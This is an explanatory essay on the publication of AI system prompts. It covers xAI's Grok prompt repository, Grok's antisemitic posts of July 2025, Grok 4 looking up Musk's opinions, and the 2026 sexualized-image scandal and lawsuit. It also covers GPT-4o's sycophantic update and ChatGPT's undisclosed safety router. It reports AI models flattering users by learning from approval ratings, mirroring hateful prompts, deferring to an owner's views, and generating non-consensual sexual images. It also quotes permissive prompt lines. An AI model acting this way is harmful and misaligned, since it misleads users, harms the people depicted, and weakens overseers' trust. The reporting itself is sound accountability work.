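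The repository, called grok-prompts, was online by May 16. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese guide to the release, listed prompts for four products: the Grok chat assistant, its DeepSearch research feature, a feature on X called Grok Explain, and the bot that replies to posts, which was at the center of the May incident. xAI's GitHub page describes the contents as prompts for "our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X", and neither list mentions the API.

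techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies it had checked that made their system prompts public. Wiggers reported that xAI would also publish a changelog. The repository's commits can partly serve as a changelog, but they record changes to the public files, and the person who uploads a file may not be the one who changed the live prompt.

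Much of the text was practical. The chat assistant's prompt told Grok 3 that it could analyze X profiles, posts and links, as well as images, PDFs and other files that users uploaded. It also explained what to do if a user wanted Grok to forget something from an earlier conversation. Heise judged the prompts essentially technical and found no evidence in them of an attempt to influence content. That judgment is a little too generous, because one instruction told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", which could affect how it answered questions about history or politics. The instruction might also explain the Holocaust answer without the unauthorized edit, a possibility readers could consider only because xAI had published it.

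They could not find the May edit in the same way. xAI opened the repository after restoring the earlier prompt and did not include the unauthorized version for comparison. The chat assistant's file was named grok3_official0330_p1, in which "0330" may refer to March 30, more than six weeks before the edit.

The published files also differ slightly from the prompts the model receives. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, xAI published the files as templates in Jinja2, a format that software fills in to produce the final text, and some contain conditional lines. The chat assistant's prompt includes the line about searching the web and X only if the disable_search setting is off, and the lines about memory only if enable_memory is on. Those two settings alone allow four versions of the prompt, and the file does not show which one a particular user gets. 大林AI (2025), in *Grok 和 Claude 的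 prompt 提示词学习*, reminded readers who wanted to reuse the prompts that they would have to replace this template code themselves.

Conditions of this kind do little harm to transparency because the reader can see the text that each setting adds. Template variables can hide more, because the file shows the name of each blank but not the text that fills it, which might be today's date or several paragraphs of instructions. If Fraser was right that the May instruction was in a separate block inserted into the conversation, someone could make a similar edit without changing the public template.

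The largest weakness was that employees updated the repository by hand, as a separate task from changing Grok. xAI had said it would update the files regularly, but an employee who bypassed review to edit the live prompt would have no reason to copy the edit into the public files. Even an approved change could be missing if someone forgot to upload it. In July 2025, after xAI blamed a new incident on instructions that had never appeared in the repository, Willison called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job". He wanted the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. xAI could have gone further by having Grok load its prompts directly from the public repository, so that nobody could change the live text without leaving a public commit.

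## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the instructions missing from the public repository

Less than two months after xAI opened its repository, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X. Reporters searched the public files and found a recent change that seemed to explain the posts. A few days later, xAI blamed a different set of instructions and singled out lines that had never been in the repository.

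### From a public edit to the posts of July 8

Musk had complained for weeks about Grok's politics. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok had described right-wing political violence since 2016 as more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". On July 4, he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

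Two days later xAI added two instructions to Grok's published system prompt, telling it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. The Verge reported the new lines on July 7 in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, and cautioned that xAI might also have made changes out of public view.

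The worst posts came on Tuesday, July 8. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists", and Grok responded with remarks about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and it later described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

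xAI later wrote that it disabled the bot on X at 3:13 PM Pacific time. That evening it deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt but, according to eWeek, kept the one about biased media. The Decoder put the deletion before the halt in text replies, which would suggest that removing the line had helped to stop the posts. But an early version of The Verge's *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* noted that the line was still in the public file when the replies had already stopped. The Verge's order is more convincing because its reporters checked the file at the time. Even so, xAI updated that file by hand and may have changed the live bot earlier.

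The first explanations were short and did not agree. Grok's X account blamed "an earlier model iteration" that evening, while Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Neither mentioned the system prompt. By then Turkey had blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

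### The apology and the missing lines

xAI apologized in the night of July 11 to 12. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) described the statement as a rare apology and explanation from the company. In it, xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which presumably means software that prepares a request before the bot's model receives it. The update went live at about 11 PM Pacific on Monday, July 7, and stayed live for 16 hours. It brought back deprecated code, which is code that developers have retired but not removed, and that code appended eleven old instructions to the bot's prompt. xAI added that the underlying language model was not the cause and that the update had not affected any other Grok service.

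To find which instructions were responsible, xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether its behavior changes. They blamed three lines that, according to the company, led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

Two of the eleven instructions on the list appear word for word in Volcengine's copy of the files xAI published in May, but the three that xAI blamed do not.

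| Instruction in the apology | Did xAI blame it? | In the files of May 16, 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | Yes | No |
| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" | Yes | No |
| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" | Yes | No |
| "You are extremely skeptical" | No | Yes, for the bot on X |
| "Avoid stating the obvious or simple reactions" | No | Yes, for Grok Explain |

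xAI could have added the blamed lines to the repository between May and July, so the launch files alone do not settle the matter. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked at the later history and reported that the line about offending people was not there either. Even xAI's statement has two versions of that line. The full list says "You tell like it is", while the list of culprits says "You tell it like it is". The difference hardly matters to the meaning, but it leaves readers unsure of the exact text, which a copy of the original file would have given them.

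The old instructions may have been missing at first for an innocent reason. xAI opened the repository with the prompts it was then using, and it had perhaps already retired this set. The two sets share sentences, which suggests that both came from the same earlier text. But once the update went live, Grok also received the old instructions, and for 16 hours the public files did not match what it was running on.

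The automatic repository updates that Willison wanted might not have revealed the old lines. If the software appended them after filling in the prompt file, an automatic copy of the file would still have lacked them. To catch such an error, xAI would have had to publish the finished text that the model received, or at least compare it with the public version.

xAI disclosed much more than it had in May. This time it gave the instructions, the start and end of the fault, and an account of how they affected the bot. It did not say who had made the update or whether anyone had reviewed it. The statement describes the tests xAI runs before it changes Grok, including attempts to provoke bad behavior, but leaves open whether this update went through them. Nor did xAI call the update unauthorized, so it may have been an approved change with an unexpected effect, and a rule against unreviewed edits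 would not have prevented it.

The statement also leaves it unclear whether the monitoring team that xAI had promised in May was effective. The company wrote that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, so at least three hours passed before it disabled the bot. It announced further monitoring tools and pre-release checks but did not describe them.

### Which instructions caused the posts

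There are two candidates: the line that xAI published on July 6 and the old instructions that its software appended on July 7.

The published line probably affected Grok's political answers. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that the bot's answers had tilted right after the prompt change. The *New York Times* later tested this with 41 questions and xAI's past prompts. As The Decoder reported, Grok under the July 6 prompt associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016, the reverse of the answer that had annoyed Musk. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, although it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. These tests are good evidence that short published instructions can shift political answers, but a shift on government spending is far less extreme than praise for Hitler.

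Within days, xAI restored a slightly stricter version of the line, which asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". This is also evidence that the line was not the main cause, because restoring it would have been reckless if xAI's experiments had just traced the posts to it. But xAI may have wanted the policy badly enough to take that risk.

The appended instructions fit the posts better, because they told the bot to reflect the tone of what it was answering, and many of its worst replies went to people who were encouraging it. Musk's complaint that Grok was too compliant is also consistent with this. Mirroring explains less about the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, sometimes appeared unprompted, although the instruction not to fear giving offense might account for some of those.

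However, the evidence against these instructions comes almost entirely from xAI, which published its conclusion but not the results of its ablations. xAI also had an interest in this conclusion, since a software accident is less embarrassing than a deliberate instruction backed by its owner. Its statement also omits the July 6 line. That line was apparently still in the prompt when the old instructions came back, so the bot may have been told both to make politically incorrect claims and not to worry about offending people. xAI could have tested the two together and separately, but it has not said whether it did.

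The times of the posts are another check. If Grok made similar posts before 11 PM on July 7, the appended instructions could not be the whole cause. Many of the posts have since been deleted, so anyone checking now would need screenshots with reliable times.

Neither set of instructions fully explains why Grok went so far. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, because a small change to the prompt could not push other models into Nazism. Even if the prompt had triggered the behavior, he argued, xAI must have been less strict about safety than other companies. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly pointed NPR to the unfiltered internet text on which developers first train such models. xAI's statement that the fault was independent of the model is therefore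 true only in a narrow sense, because even if the update left the weights unchanged, they determined how Grok would respond to the new text.

The appended instructions probably triggered the posts of July 8. The published line may have made them worse, and a better-trained model might not have written such posts even when given both.

### How a correct record pointed to the wrong cause

Before the apology, reporters had good reason to suspect the published line. It was new, it concerned political offense, the posts followed within two days, and xAI deleted the line the same evening. Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reported "some clues" in the repository. NPR wrote that the behavior "appeared to stem from" the weekend's update. Experts Czopek consulted attributed the behavior to Grok's instructions and training material, and one, Alex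 Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, warned that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

On July 10, Willison also named both new public lines as the likely cause. Two days later he added a note that xAI had blamed different instructions, which it had not published. His guess was reasonable given the evidence he had, but what he had read in the repository could be accurate and still leave out the most important change.

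When a company publishes nothing, people have to guess among many causes. In this case, most readers suspected the one change they could see in xAI's public repository. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, instead suggested in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that xAI had quietly begun to use its next model, Grok 4. That guess does not match xAI's later account either, but it allowed for a change that the repository would not show.

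The confusion continued after xAI apologized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* includes an order not to shy away from politically incorrect statements among the outdated instructions. That order came from the public prompt and was not one of the eleven instructions xAI listed. The mistake is easy to make because the public prompt encourages claims that are "politically incorrect", while the listed instructions tell Grok not to fear people who are "politically correct".

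Confusing the published line with the appended instructions leads to the wrong remedy as well as the wrong explanation. If the published line caused the posts, then xAI chose a dangerous policy and should change it. If the appended instructions caused them, deleting the published line would not fix the problem, and xAI needs to find out how retired text could return to a live product without anyone noticing.

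### The published fix for Grok 4

Another problem appeared within days, and this time the repository was more useful. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

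The published prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides and contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so based its answers on his views. When people asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, they got a longer answer with a range of sources.

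The absence of an instruction was weaker evidence than it seemed, because xAI had just admitted that unpublished text could reach the bot on X. But users could watch Grok 4 run the searches, and xAI soon gave much the same explanation. In a comment added to the public prompt by July 13, xAI wrote that this behavior was not the policy it wanted for "a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

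On July 15, xAI described two faults and pointed readers to the changes on GitHub. When asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for those of xAI or Musk. When asked for its surname, it searched the web because it has none, and sometimes returned "MechaHitler", by then a viral meme. Willison (2025) linked to the two commits that addressed these faults. One added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The other added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, perhaps because the first wording had not been enough.

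Here outsiders had the old text, the new text and the reason for the change, and they could repeat the questions to see whether the answers improved. They could also read parts of the prompt that xAI had not highlighted. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that Grok 4's instructions still included the "politically incorrect" line. But the published prompt would not show the promised fix to the model, so if Grok 4 later stopped looking up Musk's posts, readers could not tell whether the new prompt or the model fix was responsible.

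A claim that xAI was hiding the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version that spends longer on each question, remains unconfirmed. On July 12, Willison passed on an anonymous user's report that this version refused to show its prompt and confirmed that it had been instructed not to. He then added two corrections, writing that the refusal might have been a display fault caused by formatting tags in the prompt, and that the prompt text another user obtained might have been the instructions for ordinary Grok 4, which Grok had found on the web. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell.

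### The companion prompts

xAI launched a set of animated companions on July 14, the day before it explained the Grok 4 fix. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime character. According to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, an X user posted what they said were Ani's instructions that same day, including a line that made it the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend".

Stronger evidence came in August, when 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and several other characters. The other characters included a doctor, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on the message board 4chan and watches Infowars videos. The conspiracist's prompt also included an instruction to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. Social Media Today described some of these personas as still to come,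 so xAI may not have used every prompt publicly.

A character who believes in conspiracies can be harmless entertainment for someone who chose it. A therapist or doctor persona is a more serious concern because people may act on its advice. The persona's instructions would show what limits xAI had set.

The companion prompts were probably never in the repository. The May 2025 files predate the companions, and xAI's description of the repository does not mention them. A summary of the repository's contents that SourcePulse displayed in May 2026 does not mention them either, although the summary may be incomplete. xAI's description also does not indicate that other Grok products have their own prompts.

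In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated the repository on November 18, 2025, almost ten months earlier, although it had promised regular updates. It is hard to believe that xAI changed no prompts for the chat assistant or the X bot in that time.

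## Grok's sexualized images of 2026 and the use of published instructions by reporters and in court

About five weeks after xAI's last recorded update to its prompt repository, users of X found that Grok would undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's picture with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. In the scandal that followed, a news report and then a lawsuit used xAI's published instructions as evidence against the company.

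### The images and the January restrictions

According to Fortune (2026), the problem grew rapidly in late December 2025, when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter images that other people had posted. The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. The New York Times (2026) reported that the group used a statistical model to estimate that Grok made just over three million sexualized images from December 29 to January 8, or 65 percent of the total for those 11 days. The estimate includes about 23,000 images depicting children.

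Other counts were lower. Three million images in 11 days is more than 11,000 an hour, but Lawfare cited researchers who estimated that users requested up to 6,700 undressed images an hour. The researchers may have defined a sexualized image differently. They also had no direct way to measure consent, although campaigners later described all three million images as non-consensual.

xAI limited the feature to paying users around January 9, 2026. In mid-January it said that it had restricted image editing and blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". When Reuters tested Grok in early February, it still made sexualized images of people, even after the testers warned that the subjects did not consent.

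### What Ars Technica found in the public files

In January 2026, Ars Technica checked the public safety instructions in xAI's repository and found that xAI had last updated them two months earlier, although Grok's account on X had posted about urgent fixes. The instructions included a direction to "assume good intent", but they also prohibited child sexual abuse material.

The Grok account's statements about fixes were weak evidence because a chatbot wrote them. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and is suing xAI over images of her, told PBS that Grok acknowledged she had not consented, promised to stop, and then produced more images. The dates in the repository were better evidence because they did not depend on Grok's description of itself, but they could show only that xAI had not published a new prompt. In November 2026 the company said it had "acted promptly to tighten" the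 protections of Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). If that is true, the company made those changes without leaving any trace in the repository.

The instruction to assume good intent was consistent with xAI's wider policy. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, describes the company's most basic safeguard as training and instructing its models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. This standard works poorly for altered photographs, because a request to put a woman in a bikini looks the same whether she or a stranger wrote it. A model that assumes good intent will tend to comply.

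Still, the direction cannot explain everything Grok did. In Reuters' tests, the users said outright that the subjects did not consent, so Grok did not have to infer the users' intentions. Either it ignored the warning or its instructions did not make lack of consent a reason to refuse.

### Jess Asato's claim in the High Court

Jess Asato, a British Labour member of parliament, condemned the images in a post on January 6. Around January 11, users began using Grok to make sexualized images of her too. One video, based on a television interview with her, showed a group of men chloroforming her and preparing to assault her. X repeatedly rejected complaints from her and others and removed the material only after a lawyer intervened, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

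Asato filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London on June 3, 2026. On July 28 her lawyers published the particulars of claim, the document that sets out a claimant's case in detail. Between them, JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) and a Reuters report on GDN Online give four of the instructions that her lawyers cite:

- "assume good intent"
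- "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content"
- "no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes"
- a direction not to help users who are "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity"

Reuters called these prompts internal, but AInauten, a news digest repeating the *Guardian*'s report, described them as "publicly posted instructions". Ars Technica had found the first of them in xAI's public files.

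Asato's lawyers use the instructions to argue that Grok's behavior resulted from xAI's choices. They allege that xAI told Grok to accept requests that other chatbots would refuse, and that it had weakened earlier safety filters. Her solicitor Ravi Naik said that such choices "should carry legal consequences". The company says that users broke its terms of service and worked around its safeguards. The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* points out that the claim depends less on how quickly X removed images than on whether a company is responsible for what it designed its system to do.

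The fourth instruction favors xAI, since it required Grok to refuse some requests. But it offered limited protection because it depended on what counted as a crime. Sharing an intimate deepfake was already an offence in Britain, but creating one became an offence only in February 2026, after users had made the images of Asato.

xAI could also point to the word "fictional" in the third instruction, because Asato is a real person. On an ordinary reading, permission to write violent erotic fiction does not extend to a video of a named politician. The second instruction, as quoted, is not limited to fiction, so it is more damaging to xAI than the third.

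One of Asato's two main legal grounds is misuse of private information, a civil wrong that protects information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. In Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* (2026), Audibert, another of her solicitors, says she expects the argument to be about whether a deepfake counts as an image of the victim for this purpose. Grok's instructions have little bearing on that question because it concerns the picture and the person in it.

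The instructions matter more to the second ground, data protection. Asato's lawyers argue that xAI was the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is used, both when it designed and instructed Grok and when it published Grok's images. They cite five articles of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, including Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into a system's design. An instruction that lifted restrictions on sexual content, with no exception for real people, would be relevant evidence that xAI failed to do this.

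She is asking for damages, a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, and an order requiring the company to delete every copy of the images. The order would also require "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from generating images of her or training on her data. A rewritten prompt would probably not satisfy that demand, because it would not be reliably effective or permanent.

### xAI's defence

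xAI, by then renamed SpaceXSI, denied liability in a written defence dated October 29, 2026. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reports two main arguments. The company says that reasonable people would recognize the images it left online as AI-generated, fictitious and implausible, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It had removed others that broke its terms, including the chloroform video. It also denies breaching her data protection rights, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It says she is not entitled to the order she wants.

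As reported, neither argument includes a challenge to the wording of the published instructions, but the second shifts attention from xAI's text to what users typed. Asato replied that the company admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls. If she has described the admission correctly, each image resulted only partly from the user's words.

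The day before the defence was dated, Tech Times UK reported that the court had not granted the order Asato had requested. Her allegations about the instructions and their effects remain untested.

### What a text prompt can show about an image generator

The system prompt goes to a language model, which often writes a description that a separate image model turns into a picture. Classifiers can then block the description, the picture or both. If xAI set up Grok this way, a picture of Asato depended on at least the language model's description, the image model's training and the classifiers, as well as the published prompt.

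*Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies, lists the repository's contents and includes none of these. By November 2025, the repository had grown to include prompts for Grok 4 and text that xAI inserted before API requests, but the list does not mention Grok Imagine.

Like other published prompts, these instructions are better evidence of what the company wanted than of why a particular reply or image appeared. A company is unlikely to write by accident that there are no restrictions on adult sexual content, and the wording about clear criminal intent matches its safety framework. But Asato's lawyers say the assault video included details that no user asked for, such as the men pulling up her clothing. An instruction that permits sexual content does not direct Grok to add it, so those details may have come from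 the rewriting step or the image model.

A company can also combine a permissive prompt with strict filters. If xAI's filters had blocked every sexualized image of a real person, the same instructions would have done little harm to people like Asato. The allegation that xAI weakened its filters therefore needs evidence beyond the prompt. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI policy at Stanford, told PBS that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems.

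xAI published the instructions no later than November 2025, but users made the images of Asato in January 2026. Staff updated the repository by hand, so the published text may not match what Grok received on those days, and a court would need xAI's own records to check. It would also help to rerun the original requests with and without the disputed lines, as xAI did with Grok's instructions after the antisemitic posts of July 2025, but only xAI has the software to do that properly.

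Audibert said that her side has "very limited information" about how Grok works. Even incomplete public instructions are valuable to a claimant in that position. In an English civil case, the parties usually set out their claims before they have to hand over relevant documents. Asato's lawyers could quote specific sentences from the instructions at a stage when they would otherwise have had only the images and guesses about how Grok works. The quotations may also help them argue later for access to the filters and rewriting instructions.

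### The repository during 2026

xAI apparently did not update the repository in response to the scandal. On May 31, 2026, SourcePulse dated its last commit to six months earlier and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "inactive", although its summary on the same page still called the project actively updated. The GitHub page still showed nothing newer in September. The Future of Life Institute had credited xAI with regular releases in November 2025, the month in which they stopped.

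The live prompts probably continued to change. An unofficial collection by elifuzz contains a prompt for Grok 4.2, dated February 17, 2026, in which Grok leads a team of other AI agents and writes the final answer, instead of answering alone. Nobody has confirmed that the text is genuine. If the copy is accurate, xAI rewrote much of the prompt but kept the rule against helping users who are clearly trying to commit crimes, and readers of the official repository could not see that it had done either.

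By April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products. He had followed xAI's repository closely in 2025, so he had presumably stopped counting xAI.

xAI did publish something else that summer. In July, users discovered that Grok Build, its programming tool, could upload entire folders from their computers to xAI's servers, including passwords and private photographs. The company disabled the feature and released the tool's entire code, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reported. Like the original repository, this release followed a public embarrassment. It concerned a different product, however, and did not update the public record for the chat assistant or the bot on X.

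### How legal risk affects the decision to publish

Asato's case gives other companies a reason to keep their prompts private. xAI published its instructions, and its opponents quoted them. The Future of Life Institute found no transparency about system prompts at Google DeepMind or Meta in November 2025. If either company had given its chatbot the same permissive instructions, a claimant would have had to obtain them through a leak or a court. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to publish nothing, or only the sentences that sound responsible.

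Keeping prompts secret gives a company less of an advantage than it seems. A court can order the company to hand them over, users can often extract them, and claimants also have other evidence. Oregon and Virginia sued xAI and related companies on November 23, 2026, over sexualized images that included depictions of children. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that they failed to disclose known risks. A company that kept its prompts secret but advertised its product as safe could face the same allegations.

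Publishing instructions can also help a defendant. xAI can point to its written rules against child sexual abuse material and assisting crime, which were public before the scandal. Those rules are more credible than a policy written after a lawsuit, although xAI would still have to explain why Grok so often failed to refuse.

xAI's last commit to the repository came more than six months before Asato filed her claim and more than a month before the wave of images began, so the lawsuit cannot be why the updates stopped. It may be a reason not to resume them. The release of Grok Build's code does not show how willing xAI was to publish after seeing its own words used in court, because it came about two weeks before Asato's lawyers published the instructions they were relying on.

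## ChatGPT in 2025: a flattering update and the rerouting of sensitive conversations

The Grok incidents of 2025 began with text that somebody added to a prompt, but two disputes over ChatGPT that year had other causes. In April OpenAI released a retrained model that flattered users, and in September users found that OpenAI was sending some emotional messages to a different model from the one they had chosen. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, and publishing it would probably not have revealed the cause of either problem.

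### The update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing a new version on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality" (Neowin, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025). The new version was not yet available through the API, so a researcher testing GPT-4o there would have missed the flattery.

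OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the April 25 update to GPT-4o in one short paragraph. The company wrote that it had adjusted when the model saves memories and improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics. It said it had also made "subtle changes to the way it responds", so that the model was "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

Users soon found that ChatGPT agreed with them about almost everything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and it wrote them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behavior, called sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate a model's answers.

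By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, and it added the rollback to the release notes on April 29.

### How the update passed review

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin". On May 2, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

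According to the second account, OpenAI trains each update partly by having the model write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree more.

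OpenAI believed that the user-rating signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Staff had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The company also wrote that ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of each change, so the user ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

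Before the release, OpenAI ran its offline tests, which use prepared questions rather than live users, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare results, and they seemed to like it. Neither kind of test was designed to detect sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was particularly weak protection because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so a flattering model could do well in both.

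Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and released the update. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised that problems with a model's behavior could block future releases, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment.

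OpenAI's staff followed the review process and a bad update still passed, whereas somebody at xAI bypassed review in May 2025. A rule against unreviewed edits would therefore have made no difference at OpenAI. The second account is valuable because it explains the decision, including the evidence against it, though it does not identify the team or executive who made it.

### What a published prompt would have shown

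OpenAI attributes the flattery to training, so someone comparing published versions of ChatGPT's prompt on Saturday would have found no explanation for it. By Monday, they would have found new text about flattery, which OpenAI had added on Sunday night as a remedy.

That could easily have misled people, and something similar may have happened. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* referred readers to Willison and the academic Ethan Mollick for a change in the system prompt "that may have caused this". OpenAI had not yet published its account of the Sunday edit. If that edit was the change Willison and Mollick had noticed, people had mistaken the fix for the cause of the sycophancy.

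The text of the edit would still have been useful. Outsiders could have tested it on the flattering model, and the results would have been good evidence of how far a prompt can correct a training problem. OpenAI did not include the text in its account or say whether it kept the edit after the rollback.

A better release note would have helped more. If OpenAI had disclosed on April 25 that it had begun training on thumbs-up ratings, critics would have had a good explanation within hours instead of a week later. But the company could not have warned users about flattery it had not measured. It had admitted to this difficulty in the August 2024 release note for another GPT-4o update, writing that it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed but that working out how was "an ongoing area of research".

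In the May account, OpenAI acknowledged that its release notes had contained too little information. Although Altman had posted about the update, the company had not announced it proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. OpenAI promised to "proactively communicate about the updates we're making to the models in ChatGPT", even subtle ones, and to explain known limitations when announcing smaller updates.

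### Sensitive conversations sent to another model

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made ChatGPT choose automatically between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Subscribers could still pick a model, and some preferred GPT-4o. In early September, the company said it would also route conversations showing "acute distress" to reasoning models.

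Late in the month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models more often than this suggested. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a critical user, lex-au, dates the discovery to September 27, when a post on X presented technical data from ChatGPT. The data showed the system sending messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder also reported that users had identified a model by that name.

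Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI had started testing a new system that could switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system chose separately for each message, and any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

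Turley wrote that OpenAI had mentioned the switching before, which was partly true. But The Decoder noted that his description was much broader than the one in the early September announcement. Someone who writes to ChatGPT about a bad week at work is having an emotional conversation but is probably not in acute distress, so they could not have learned from the announcement that OpenAI might switch models.

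Subscribers were angry about both the switching and the secrecy. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* confirmed that they could not turn the switching off and that it was unclear when it happened. It quoted a user who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another user wrote that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" after a switch to GPT-5. If so, ChatGPT was displaying the wrong model, which is worse than displaying none.

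Asking ChatGPT which model is active may not reveal which one wrote the previous reply. The system chooses a model for each message, and because the question isn't emotional, it may go to the user's usual model. The answer could then correctly name that model even though a different one wrote the previous reply. A label on every reply would avoid this problem.

OpenAI had a serious reason for switching models. People in crisis confide in ChatGPT, and GPT-4o had shown in April how badly a flattering model could respond to them. But OpenAI could have labeled the switch and still sent those messages to a safer model. A visible switch could upset someone who is already distressed, though the September complaints suggest that discovering a hidden one can too.

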